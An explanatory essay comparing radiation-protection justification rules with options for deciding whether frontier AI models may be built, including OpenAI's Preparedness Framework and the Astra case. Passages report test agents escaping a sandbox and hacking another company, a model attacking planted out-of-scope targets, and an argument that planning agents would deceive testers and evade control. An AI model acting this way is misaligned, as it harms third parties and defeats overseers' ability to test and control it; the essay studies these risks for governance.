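# Generic or model-by-model decisions on whether frontier AI may be built

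## How radiation protection separates the general decision from the particular one

Any system that requires official permission for an activity needs a unit of decision, meaning what a single yes or no covers. For frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far), the unit could be the whole field, a class of models, or each attempt to build one. Radiation protection specialists faced a similar choice long ago and adopted more than one unit. They first ask whether a type of activity does more good than harm. In medicine, they then ask the same question about a defined procedure, and again about its use for an individual patient.

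The framework comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity that the International Congress of Radiology created in 1928. ICRP only advises, but virtually all national regulations and international standards in the field build on its advice, according to *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*.

### Justification, optimisation and dose limits

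The first of the three principles in ICRP's system is justification, which requires that a decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". ICRP counts the activity's other risks, costs and benefits as well as the radiation, which it notes is sometimes a small part of the total harm. The net benefit only has to be positive. ICRP considers finding the best of all the alternatives to be beyond the responsibility of radiation authorities.

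For example, in a January 2007 draft of its report on medicine, ICRP (2007) observes that chest fluoroscopy, which gives a moving X-ray image, may do more good than harm for serious lung conditions, but that a country with substantial resources will probably prefer ordinary chest X-rays, which have a larger ratio of good to harm. A poorer country might reasonably choose fluoroscopy if it had nothing better. Both procedures can pass the test of justification.

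Optimisation is the second step and applies only to activities that have passed the first test. It means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. The 2007 draft gives the example of the antiscatter grid, a part of the X-ray machine that sharpens the picture. Removing it cuts the dose by a factor of two to four. The loss of image quality outweighs that gain for an adult's abdomen but not for a small child's, so the radiographer removes the grid only for the child. The radiographer makes this choice without reopening the question of whether abdominal X-rays are worth having.

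Dose limits, the third principle, cap the total dose that one person may receive from all regulated sources in planned situations. They protect workers and the public but do not apply to patients. ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) explains that a patient often has a severe or even life-threatening condition that matters more than the radiation, and that a cap would often do more harm than good. The patient who bears the risk also generally gets the benefit. Without a cap, medicine has to rely on justification and optimisation, which is probably why its version of justification is much more elaborate than industry's.

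A refusal at the first stage can be as general as an approval. British law forbids adding radioactive substances to toys and personal ornaments, and no manufacturer can escape the ban by showing that a particular brooch gives off very little radiation.

### Three levels in medicine

The first level concerns whether the proper use of radiation in medicine does more good than harm. ICRP takes for granted that it does and names no body to decide the question.

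The second level concerns a specified procedure with a specified objective, such as chest X-rays for patients who show relevant symptoms. Approving a scan for one purpose therefore does not approve the same scan for another. The 2007 draft gives this decision to national professional bodies, together with health authorities and radiation regulators. They judge whether the procedure will improve diagnosis or treatment, or will supply necessary information. They also consider benefits to the patient's family and to society, exposures of staff, and the possibility of accidents. *Justification and optimization*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance for health professionals, divides the work slightly differently, with the health authority carrying out the generic justification in conjunction with the professional bodies.

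The third-level question is whether this procedure will do more good than harm to this patient. The referring practitioner, who knows the patient's history, and the radiological practitioner, who knows the procedure, share this judgement. The IAEA asks them to treat a referral as a request for a professional opinion rather than an order. In European law, the Euratom directive's chapter on *Medical Exposures* also gives both a role.

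Suppose a doctor suspects that a patient has pneumonia and wants a chest X-ray. The first level needs no discussion. At the second, the competent bodies have already accepted chest X-rays for patients with such symptoms. The 2007 draft acknowledges that the benefit here may lie more in the doctor's confidence in the diagnosis than in any change in the outcome, but still counts it as a benefit. At the third level, the draft requires only a check that the information does not already exist, for instance in a recent image. ICRP's *Information for healthcare providers* takes the same position on simple diagnostic procedures, but qualifies it with "usually".

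Suppose a cardiologist proposes to treat another patient's heart by guiding an instrument through the blood vessels under continuous X-ray imaging. The first level is the same as before, and at the second level the profession may have accepted the procedure for this condition long ago. But according to the 2007 draft, the second level may not be enough. The practitioner and the referring physician have to consider the details of the procedure and its alternatives, the patient's characteristics, the expected dose, and the information available from earlier or planned examinations and treatment.

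The two procedures differ in how much the facts of one case can change the answer. A chest X-ray delivers a small dose, and the general decision already accounts for the symptoms that brought the patient in, so little else about the patient could change the answer. The draft puts a chest X-ray of a very elderly patient at the bottom of its scale of harm, with no chance of tissue damage and essentially no risk of cancer. The heart procedure is much higher on the scale. Complex cases need longer imaging, and above a certain dose radiation kills enough cells to injure tissue visibly. By 2007 ICRP was seeing a growing number of such injuries from unnecessarily high doses in procedures of this type. The heart procedure can therefore benefit patients on average but do some of them more harm than good, and those patients can be identified only by assessing them individually.

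A high dose is one reason to require an individual decision. The IAEA also requires one when a person without symptoms has a scan for early detection of disease outside an approved screening programme. The health authority has already made the decision for everyone scanned within such a programme. Without that general judgement, the two practitioners must justify the scan for the particular person and explain its expected benefits, risks and limitations beforehand.

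The 2007 draft also suggests defining referral criteria and categories of patient in advance, which speeds up individual decisions at the third level by moving part of the work to the second.

### How British law divides the work

British law has two levels where ICRP has three. The UK government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* traces them to the Euratom directive, which requires justification of types of practice and, for medical exposures, of each individual exposure. Separate regulations govern the justification of types of practice, and the UK government's *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019) explains how they work. A Secretary of State or a devolved administration makes each decision, which covers a "class or type of practice", meaning a group of radiation uses. It is difficult to decide how wide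 a class may be. In medicine the listed classes are broad, and a single entry covers radiography, fluoroscopy, computed tomography and nuclear medicine for diagnosis. That is nearer to ICRP's first level than to "chest X-rays for patients with relevant symptoms", and the finer distinctions are left to the referral guidelines that every employer must have.

For individual exposures, the British rules are stricter than ICRP's advice. A practitioner must justify every exposure before it takes place, even a plain chest X-ray, and *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2018* (2018) likewise require "a sufficient net benefit". Authorisation is a further step, often only a signature, that lets the hospital show that somebody made the judgement. In simple cases the individual decision is easy, because the general decision and the guidelines have already settled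 most of the relevant questions.

Outside medicine, the law sometimes accepts a substitute for justifying each exposure. Prisons and ports that scan people with non-medical equipment may instead review their use of the scanner regularly and report the results to the government.

Three further rules in the guidance matter for any attempt to carry the scheme over to another technology.

A positive generic decision does not itself permit anyone to act. The UK government describes it as only the first stage of the regulatory process. An operator must still satisfy the rules on worker safety, environmental permits and medical exposure, which control how the practice is carried out, and a proposal for a particular site must also go through planning and environmental assessment. Some of the same considerations come up again at these later stages, but the guidance says that the outcome of one process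 should not decide the other, since they weigh the factors for different purposes. A negative decision bars every operator from a new class of practice, because nobody may carry one out without a finding that it is justified.

The second rule makes an exception to the first level, allowing a clinician to use a procedure outside every approved class when one patient's needs dictate it. According to the guidance, this does not compromise safety, because the law requires each individual exposure to be justified, in a class or not. The exception is tolerable only because of this second check, since in a system with only generic decisions it would leave the patient with neither safeguard.

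Under the third rule, new evidence can reopen a decision. Anyone may apply for a review of an existing class, and the government may begin one without an application. The evidence must date from after the last published decision or, if there is none, from after 6 February 2018. It must also be important enough that it could significantly change the government's view of the balance between benefit and harm. Evidence about a rival technique with the same objective can qualify, although someone applying for a first decision need not compare the practice with its alternatives. If the government establishes that such evidence exists, it still decides whether to proceed with a review. A refusal can also be reopened if the applicant brings evidence that was not available before or whose significance has since changed.

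This formal route seems to matter less in medicine than one might expect. The 2007 draft reports that governments rarely abolish an ineffective or dangerous medical practice. Instead, doctors abandon it because of experience, new information, lawsuits or a better alternative, as when ultrasound replaced an older X-ray examination of the gallbladder. A power to reopen decisions is most useful where the people doing the work have no such reasons to stop on their own.

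The British guidance concedes that comparing benefits with detriments is likely to be subjective in most cases, so these decisions are not simply calculations. An ICRP task group described in ICRP's *Application of the Principle of Justification* was still asking in 2023 how to value benefits against radiation harm and who is responsible for the final decision. Radiation protection offers an order in which to ask the questions, and some experience of which ones can be answered for a whole class.

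### What there is to decide about in AI

A current AI model consists largely of parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is one continuous use of computing power to create or change those parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers usually follow the main run with smaller ones that make the model more useful or add a skill. They or others may then produce derived models, which are made from earlier models by further training, by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an old one) or by merging the parameters of several models.

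A single yes-or-no decision could cover frontier development as a whole, much as ICRP accepts radiation in medicine. It could also cover a capability class, which groups models by what they can do, such as materially helping someone make a biological weapon. Other options are to cover everything above a compute threshold, a stated amount of training compute, or only one training run. A combined system would add individual checks to a general approval, as medicine does, though a training run may have little in common with a patient. Derived models complicate all these options because each raises the question of whether the earlier decision still applies.

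Permission to build a model is separate from permission to release it. A developer builds a model by carrying out the training run, and releases it by letting outsiders use it, either through an online service or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download. There can be a period between training and release when only the developer has the model. Harm is possible then too, because the developer's own staff may misuse the model or an intruder may copy it.

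British radiation law makes a similar distinction for consumer products. Anyone who plans to make or import a product whose intended use probably belongs to a new class of practice must apply for a decision before starting. The law also bans the sale of products whose intended use would be an unjustified practice.

Before an AI training run, nobody can test the model, so a decision has to rest on forecasts and experience with earlier models. After the run, testers can examine the model itself, but refusing approval at that point only keeps it from the public, and the developer still has it.

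If it followed the logic of justification, however, a decision to build would have to consider release. The British guidance calls for considering all aspects of a practice at the start, and it treats radioactive waste as part of the activity that produces it, so the waste needs no separate justification. By that reasoning, the case for building a model would have to include the harm that might come from its later release, theft or misuse, even if a second decision could still prevent the release. The rule on reopening decisions is another reason to consider release at the start. If new evidence overturned an earlier approval, a developer could cancel a planned run, shut down an online service or delete its own copy of the model, but it could not recall parameters that other people had already downloaded.

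## One decision for frontier development as a whole

The broadest approach is to make one decision about building ever more capable models, whoever builds them. People who favour this approach want governments to decide first whether such development should go ahead at all, and to consider particular developers or training runs only if it should.

Nuclear power is probably the closest precedent in radiation protection. According to the IAEA's *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* (2014), a guide for governments and regulators, a state decides at the highest level of government whether to start a nuclear power programme. Broader political, economic and social concerns largely determine the outcome. As with other generic decisions, approving the programme does not license any reactor.

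### Why the whole field

When a government considers X-raying people for non-medical purposes, such as airport security, the IAEA expects it to assess the benefits and harms of both introducing the scans and not introducing them. A government can make the same comparison for frontier AI only by considering the field as a whole. If a regulator refuses one training run, every other developer's models still exist and a competitor may finish a similar model a few months later, so the refusal prevents little harm and forgoes little benefit. Nearly any single model can look tolerable if the regulator counts only its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Marginal risk is little help in judging whether the world would be better off if nobody built such models.

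Another argument is that the benefits and harms come from the programme more than from any one model. Developers can spend the income from one model on training the next, and they increasingly use the model itself to do that work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave AI's growing ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). If he is right, a model's most important effect may be the next model, which an assessment of the first model alone would leave out.

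The rule that radioactive waste counts as part of the activity that produces it offers some support for a single decision on frontier development. The parallel is imperfect because a developer can choose not to build a successor model, while a reactor cannot avoid producing waste. It is stronger if competition makes developers unlikely to stop.

The last argument is that a regulator who makes a series of small approvals never has to decide whether frontier development should go ahead. If the regulator compares each model with the one before, every step may bring a modest gain at a modest extra risk. After ten approvals, developers have built something that nobody considered as a whole. The argument depends only on the regulator taking earlier approvals as given, though risk may also build up across them.

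For example, a government that approved nuclear reactors one at a time could find each worth building without ever deciding where all the waste would go. In its 2023 workshop material, ICRP asked what to do when waste management was an afterthought. It also noted that the benefit of an activity may be short-term while the harm lies mainly in the future.

### Proposals to hold the field back

People who favor a single decision for the whole field can still disagree about what it should be. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, argued for delay. The letter, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause should be public and verifiable, it said, and include all the key actors. If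 the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

The signatories also proposed that developers build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. They wanted more confidence for systems with larger potential effects. This test resembles ICRP's principle of justification but sets a heavier burden of proof, since ICRP requires only a positive net benefit.

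Some of the letter's questions could hardly arise in an application to train one model. The signatories asked whether people should automate away all jobs or develop minds that might eventually replace humans, and argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. They wanted to halt only the race towards larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general. No general pause followed, and developers have since trained many models far more capable than GPT-4.

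In July 2026 employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees believed that automated AI research might soon accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

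The signatories addressed the whole frontier because of competition. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so somebody has to be able to slow all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. By one rough count that thezvi quotes, only about 10% of the workforce signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI, and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, but the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

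The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether or when one would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed a stop. They could all sign because the statement established what the decision would be about but left making it for later.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the statement left too much for later. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it assumed that the technology was basically good and needed only some extra care. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it as widely as experts disagree about AI. In the language of radiation protection, his complaint is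 that the employees moved on to optimisation before anyone had established justification. That seems a fair reading of the wording. But the tools they requested would work as well for stopping development as for slowing it, and one signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, said governments might urgently want an indefinite ban.

Support has also come from lawmakers. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI safety called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They evidently did not think their own laws would be enough.

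### The American yes

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. President Trump replied the next day that AI was "going to be more good than bad, but by a lot" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). This is a claim that AI as a whole has a net benefit, like ICRP's first-level judgement about radiation in medicine. At the end of the month he promised to "never stifle" the technology and said the government would not limit its development (Associated Press, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

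Trump's main argument was competition with China. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium on the same ground. The argument depends on whether a halt would cover only American companies. If it did, the United States would give up much of the benefit and remain exposed to harm from models built elsewhere. An agreement that also bound China would be a different choice. The July signatories and Amodei largely accept this objection to stopping alone, which is why they want international coordination. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Amodei asked for common standards among democratic governments and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers". The dispute is therefore partly about whether an agreement with China is possible, and partly about the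 size of the danger, since Trump dismissed the warnings as concerning things that "won't happen".

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology advisory council, rejected the premise that companies need a collective decision. He wrote that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without "anyone else's permission". Companies can stop some work by themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced it to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such a pause addresses harm from OpenAI's own models but does not give society time to prepare if competitors keep going. In the same period, Altman also spoke of pacing AI development generally.

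The administration approved frontier development in general but added very few narrower controls. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord that makes each company responsible for its own safety controls, overseen by outside auditors and a board committee. Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to 'self-police'* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. Under the IAEA's scheme, by contrast, an operator in an approved field still needs an authorisation or a formal exemption, and the regulator can attach conditions. The government's practice has been less permissive than its general statements suggest. Associated Press also mentions a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models, so approving the field did not remove the need for narrower refusals.

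### Whether frontier AI already has an unstated approval

Many uses of radiation never went through a general decision. When international bodies first formally stated the principle of justification, many types of practice were already widespread, especially in medicine and industry, and regulators in effect accepted them. The IAEA says that the justification for these practices was, in general, implicit.

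Frontier AI seems to have received something similar. Companies put general-purpose models into wide use without first having to show that building them did more good than harm. The September accord covers how companies should develop frontier AI and assumes that they will. Trump's remarks go beyond tacit acceptance by asserting a net benefit, but they fall well short of the procedure the IAEA recommends for national policy decisions. Under that procedure, a designated body collects evidence from interested parties, including the public, and reports to the government, which then publishes its decision with reasons.

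However, unstated approval can reasonably cover only what people have had a chance to observe. A hospital's chest X-rays were much the same from one year to the next, so years of use gave some evidence that they were worth having. Wide use of today's AI models is weaker evidence about their successors, because frontier developers aim to build models more capable than any already in use. The July signatories were worried about automated AI research, which they said companies might be close to achieving, and tacit acceptance of chatbots can hardly count as approval of that.

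Wide use of a practice also does not always show that anyone has considered whether it is justified. The IAEA cites a survey that found many states were using radiation to scan people for non-medical purposes, some without any formal justification. International standards now treat some of these purposes, such as detecting theft, as unjustified. Regulators can review a practice after it has been authorised, so any unstated approval of frontier AI would still leave governments free to ask now whether it should be built.

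### A moving set of unlike things

"Frontier" is hard to define in a decision that covers the whole field. The 2023 open letter set its threshold at GPT-4, which today would cover many models that nobody would call frontier. If the threshold instead rises with the best models, older ones fall outside the decision without becoming any less dangerous. Frontier models also differ in what they can do. One may be useful mainly for office work, while another can break into computer networks or do much of the work of AI research.

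Radiation authorities are reluctant to cover different practices with a single decision. For non-medical scanning, the IAEA wants a separate decision on each type of use, such as airport screening, because each has different benefits and harms. It also expects anyone applying to a regulator to define the proposed practice precisely. "Building ever more capable models" would probably be too vague to meet that requirement.

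A defender of the whole-field view can reply that the decision concerns an activity that stays recognisable while its products change, because developers keep trying to exceed the best existing model. A government can likewise approve a nuclear programme before it knows which reactor designs companies will propose. The boundary of what counts as frontier development can also be moved by an agreed procedure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes carrying out a temporary halt by restricting access to computing power. It concedes that more efficient training methods would soon make any fixed limit outdated, and suggests that an expert panel revise the limit regularly.

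This reply works better for a refusal than for an approval. Someone who refuses to let developers go beyond the present frontier does not need to know what each future model would do, because ignorance is part of the reason for refusing. Such a refusal groups unlike models together, so it also prevents some harmless and useful ones from being built. Someone who approves the whole field is vouching for models whose abilities nobody can yet describe, so a general approval needs either a narrower definition, perhaps by ability or computing power, or later checks on individual models.

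### Whether anyone can withdraw a general yes

A general approval also tends to become permanent. The IAEA warns regulators that changing a decision about an established practice may bring its own costs and risks. Before withdrawing permission for a consumer product, for example, they should consider the people who already own one. For frontier AI, the costs of reversing a decision are growing quickly. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, and Associated Press reported that American share prices slipped on 14 September at the prospect of a slower build-out. Each new generation of models adds investors and users who would lose from a reversal.

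General decisions can still include review, as they do in British law and under the IAEA's guide, and they have changed before. In 1969 ICRP generally disapproved of irradiating people for non-medical purposes such as customs examinations. After a series of aircraft hijackings, it accepted that X-ray screening of airline passengers could be justified under strict conditions. Screeners would use it on a small proportion of passengers, and only when other methods had found an unexplained object. The dose would be very low, and the passenger could choose a body search instead.

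In that case, though, ICRP relaxed a general no, and nobody had to dismantle an established industry. Reversing an approval is harder. ICRP's 2023 workshop material still lists significant new knowledge after an approval as one of the challenges of justification. Doctors often abandon a bad procedure unprompted, but according to the July employees' account, AI companies are under pressure to keep going. The power to review approvals would therefore matter more for frontier AI than for medicine, but would be harder to use.

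A government could make its approval easier to withdraw by giving it an expiry date. Development would then have to stop unless the government renewed the approval, so officials would have to justify continuing rather than stopping. The political pressure to renew would still grow with the industry.

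## Deciding by what a model can do

A government that finds the whole field too broad for a single decision can decide by capability instead. It would then give or refuse permission for a class of models, such as all models, from any developer, that can help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon.

The argument for this approach is that a model's abilities determine what harm it can do. A model that cannot find flaws in well-protected software cannot help anyone break into it, however much computing power was used to train it, so computing power is at best an indirect measure of what a model can do. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that AI agents (systems that take many steps on their own to pursue a goal) should be regulated based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

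Defining classes by ability also avoids the problem that what counts as "frontier" changes over time, since an older model that can still help make a weapon stays in its class. Most AI models belong to no dangerous class, so their developers would never have to ask permission.

People who accept this argument still disagree about what to do with a dangerous class of models. Some want to ban building them until certain conditions are met. The leading AI companies prefer to build them and add safeguards.

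### Forbidding a class

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, organised a shorter statement whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon among them. The context paragraph of the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

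The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Scientists would have to agree broadly that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to be strongly in favour. British radiation law also lets the government reopen a refusal when new evidence appears, but the signatories named in advance what would change the decision. No experiment could satisfy the second condition, because it concerns what the public wants.

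This proposal is narrower than the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted to halt the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. Developers could keep improving AI tools for medicine or office work. But the boundary is harder to apply, because no superintelligence exists to compare a new model with, as GPT-4 did. A regulator would have to judge before a training run whether it might produce one. Scientists would also have to reach their consensus from theory and from experiments on weaker systems. A critic could object that they may never reach it, and supporters can answer that the prohibition should stay in place until they do.

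*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed a ban for a different reason. It concerned long-term planning agents, AI systems that choose their actions to achieve a goal far in the future. Such an agent would usually achieve more of its goal if people could not interrupt it, which gives it an incentive to deceive them and escape their control. If it is capable enough, it can also work out that people would shut it down for misbehaving during a test, so it would behave well in the test whether or not it was safe. A more realistic test, with a real opportunity to escape, could itself be dangerous.

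Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also proposed mandatory reporting and controls on production. If testing cannot establish that a finished agent is safe, regulators have to identify such agents before they are built, based on developers' training plans and the resources they acquire. A rule about capability would then rely in practice on these proxies.

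### Allowing a class with safeguards

The best-documented permissive scheme is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide what precautions a model needs. It covers three areas, with two levels in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, makes a biological threat without human intervention |
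| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, which could show as a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

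OpenAI defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" and Critical capabilities as those that create "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

The High level mainly affects release. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model. During development it needs only security controls, mostly to prevent theft, but if the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before employees use it on a large scale. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls.

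At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", and it is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. The extra safeguards also apply to models that the company forecasts will reach that level. This forecast rule is the only part of the scheme that could take effect before a training run begins.

OpenAI (2026) still calls this framework the foundation of its approach. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. The top cyber tier in the newer document is defined almost the same way as Critical, but the document is mainly about release. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model without further precautions if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The document also defines harm more broadly, starting at more than 50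 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

Anthropic sets similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a report on the models' abilities and safety), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. A model can therefore give dangerous people considerable help and still fall outside a class, depending on where the developer sets the threshold.

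In radiation protection terms, OpenAI's scheme is closer to optimisation than to justification. The company asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not first ask whether models with a given ability do more good than harm. A government could ask that about a whole class of models. For cybersecurity, it would have to count the benefit to defenders, who can use the same ability to find flaws before attackers do and repair them.

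An assessment of dangerous abilities would leave out some harms. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework because the risks did not meet these criteria. Mass job losses, which worried the signatories of the 2023 letter, might not meet them either. A government that approved models only by their dangerous abilities would have to consider gradual effects on society separately.

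The rules also leave room for discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 version an improvement but objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance. A model classified as High therefore needs safeguards, but the classification does not determine how good they must be. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases an equally capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor. A government rule that covered every developer would need such a clause less.

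### How Astra reached the Critical level

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. The affected models included Astra, a more capable model then in development that the agents had not used.

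OpenAI's tests of Astra itself raised a separate concern. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of results, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's parameters. It also made monitoring compulsory wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

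OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert from the monitors was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

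OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

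The designation required protection against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful, unauthorised actions. The model could take such actions inside the company as well as after release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), new versions had to pass behavioural tests before employees could use them, and then go through a period of restricted use. For the public release, which began on 3 September, OpenAI added monitoring and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

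The provisional finding of 7 August affected development more than the formal designation did, because by 1 September OpenAI had already imposed the stricter controls and restarted the largest run. An advantage of acting on suspicion is that the company improved its security without waiting for a complete assessment.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. It continued some work on Astra in August while it was still defining and introducing the stronger requirements. Perhaps the company thought its existing controls were sufficient for that work, or that a provisional finding did not require a full halt. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, yet on 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision. A rule of this type needs to specify in advance what a developer must do when it suspects, but has not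 confirmed, that a model is in the class.

The July break-in also shows that harm depends on a model's tendencies and surroundings as well as its capability. OpenAI had not classified any of its earlier models as Critical, so a rule that applied only at that level would not have covered the incident. Afterwards the company tested whether models would attack planted targets outside their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model that OpenAI had rated High, did so in 55.4% of the hardest cases, and Astra never did. A defender of capability classes can point out that OpenAI believes the safeguards then in its public products would have prevented the break-in. On that view, the High class was the right one, but its safeguards should also have applied during testing.

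### What developers can forecast before training

OpenAI could not test and classify Astra until the model existed. A ban that relied on such tests to identify forbidden models would come too late to stop anyone building them, so a decision about whether a model may be built needs a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

General progress is easier to forecast than particular abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A developer could use this trend to estimate roughly how capable its next model will be overall. A regulator could not use that estimate to determine whether the model could break into a well-protected browser, because models with the same overall score can have different strengths.

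Progress on a particular test can be much more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September on the setup that the foundation treats as comparable across developers. These results show that a very low score can be a poor guide to what models will do six months later, although ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability.

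Such jumps do not require a sudden change in the underlying skill. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9^50). If its success rate on each step rises to 99%, it completes the task about 61% of the time. This example is only an illustration and does not explain the ARC-AGI-3 results, but a cyberattack that depends on several flaws has a similar structure, since one failed step can spoil it. Forecasters might see the change coming if they measured success on each step instead of counting completed attacks, which would stay near zero until late.

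OpenAI's experience gives some idea of how much notice a threshold provides. It released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by 7 August it could not rule out Critical. In its August announcements, the company attributed the Astra controls to test results, though it may also have made internal forecasts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as an obstacle to making safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

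### Tests that a model recognises

Even a test run after training may put a model in the wrong class. It can overstate the model's ability if the model has already seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had entered the training data. So it built another test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test.

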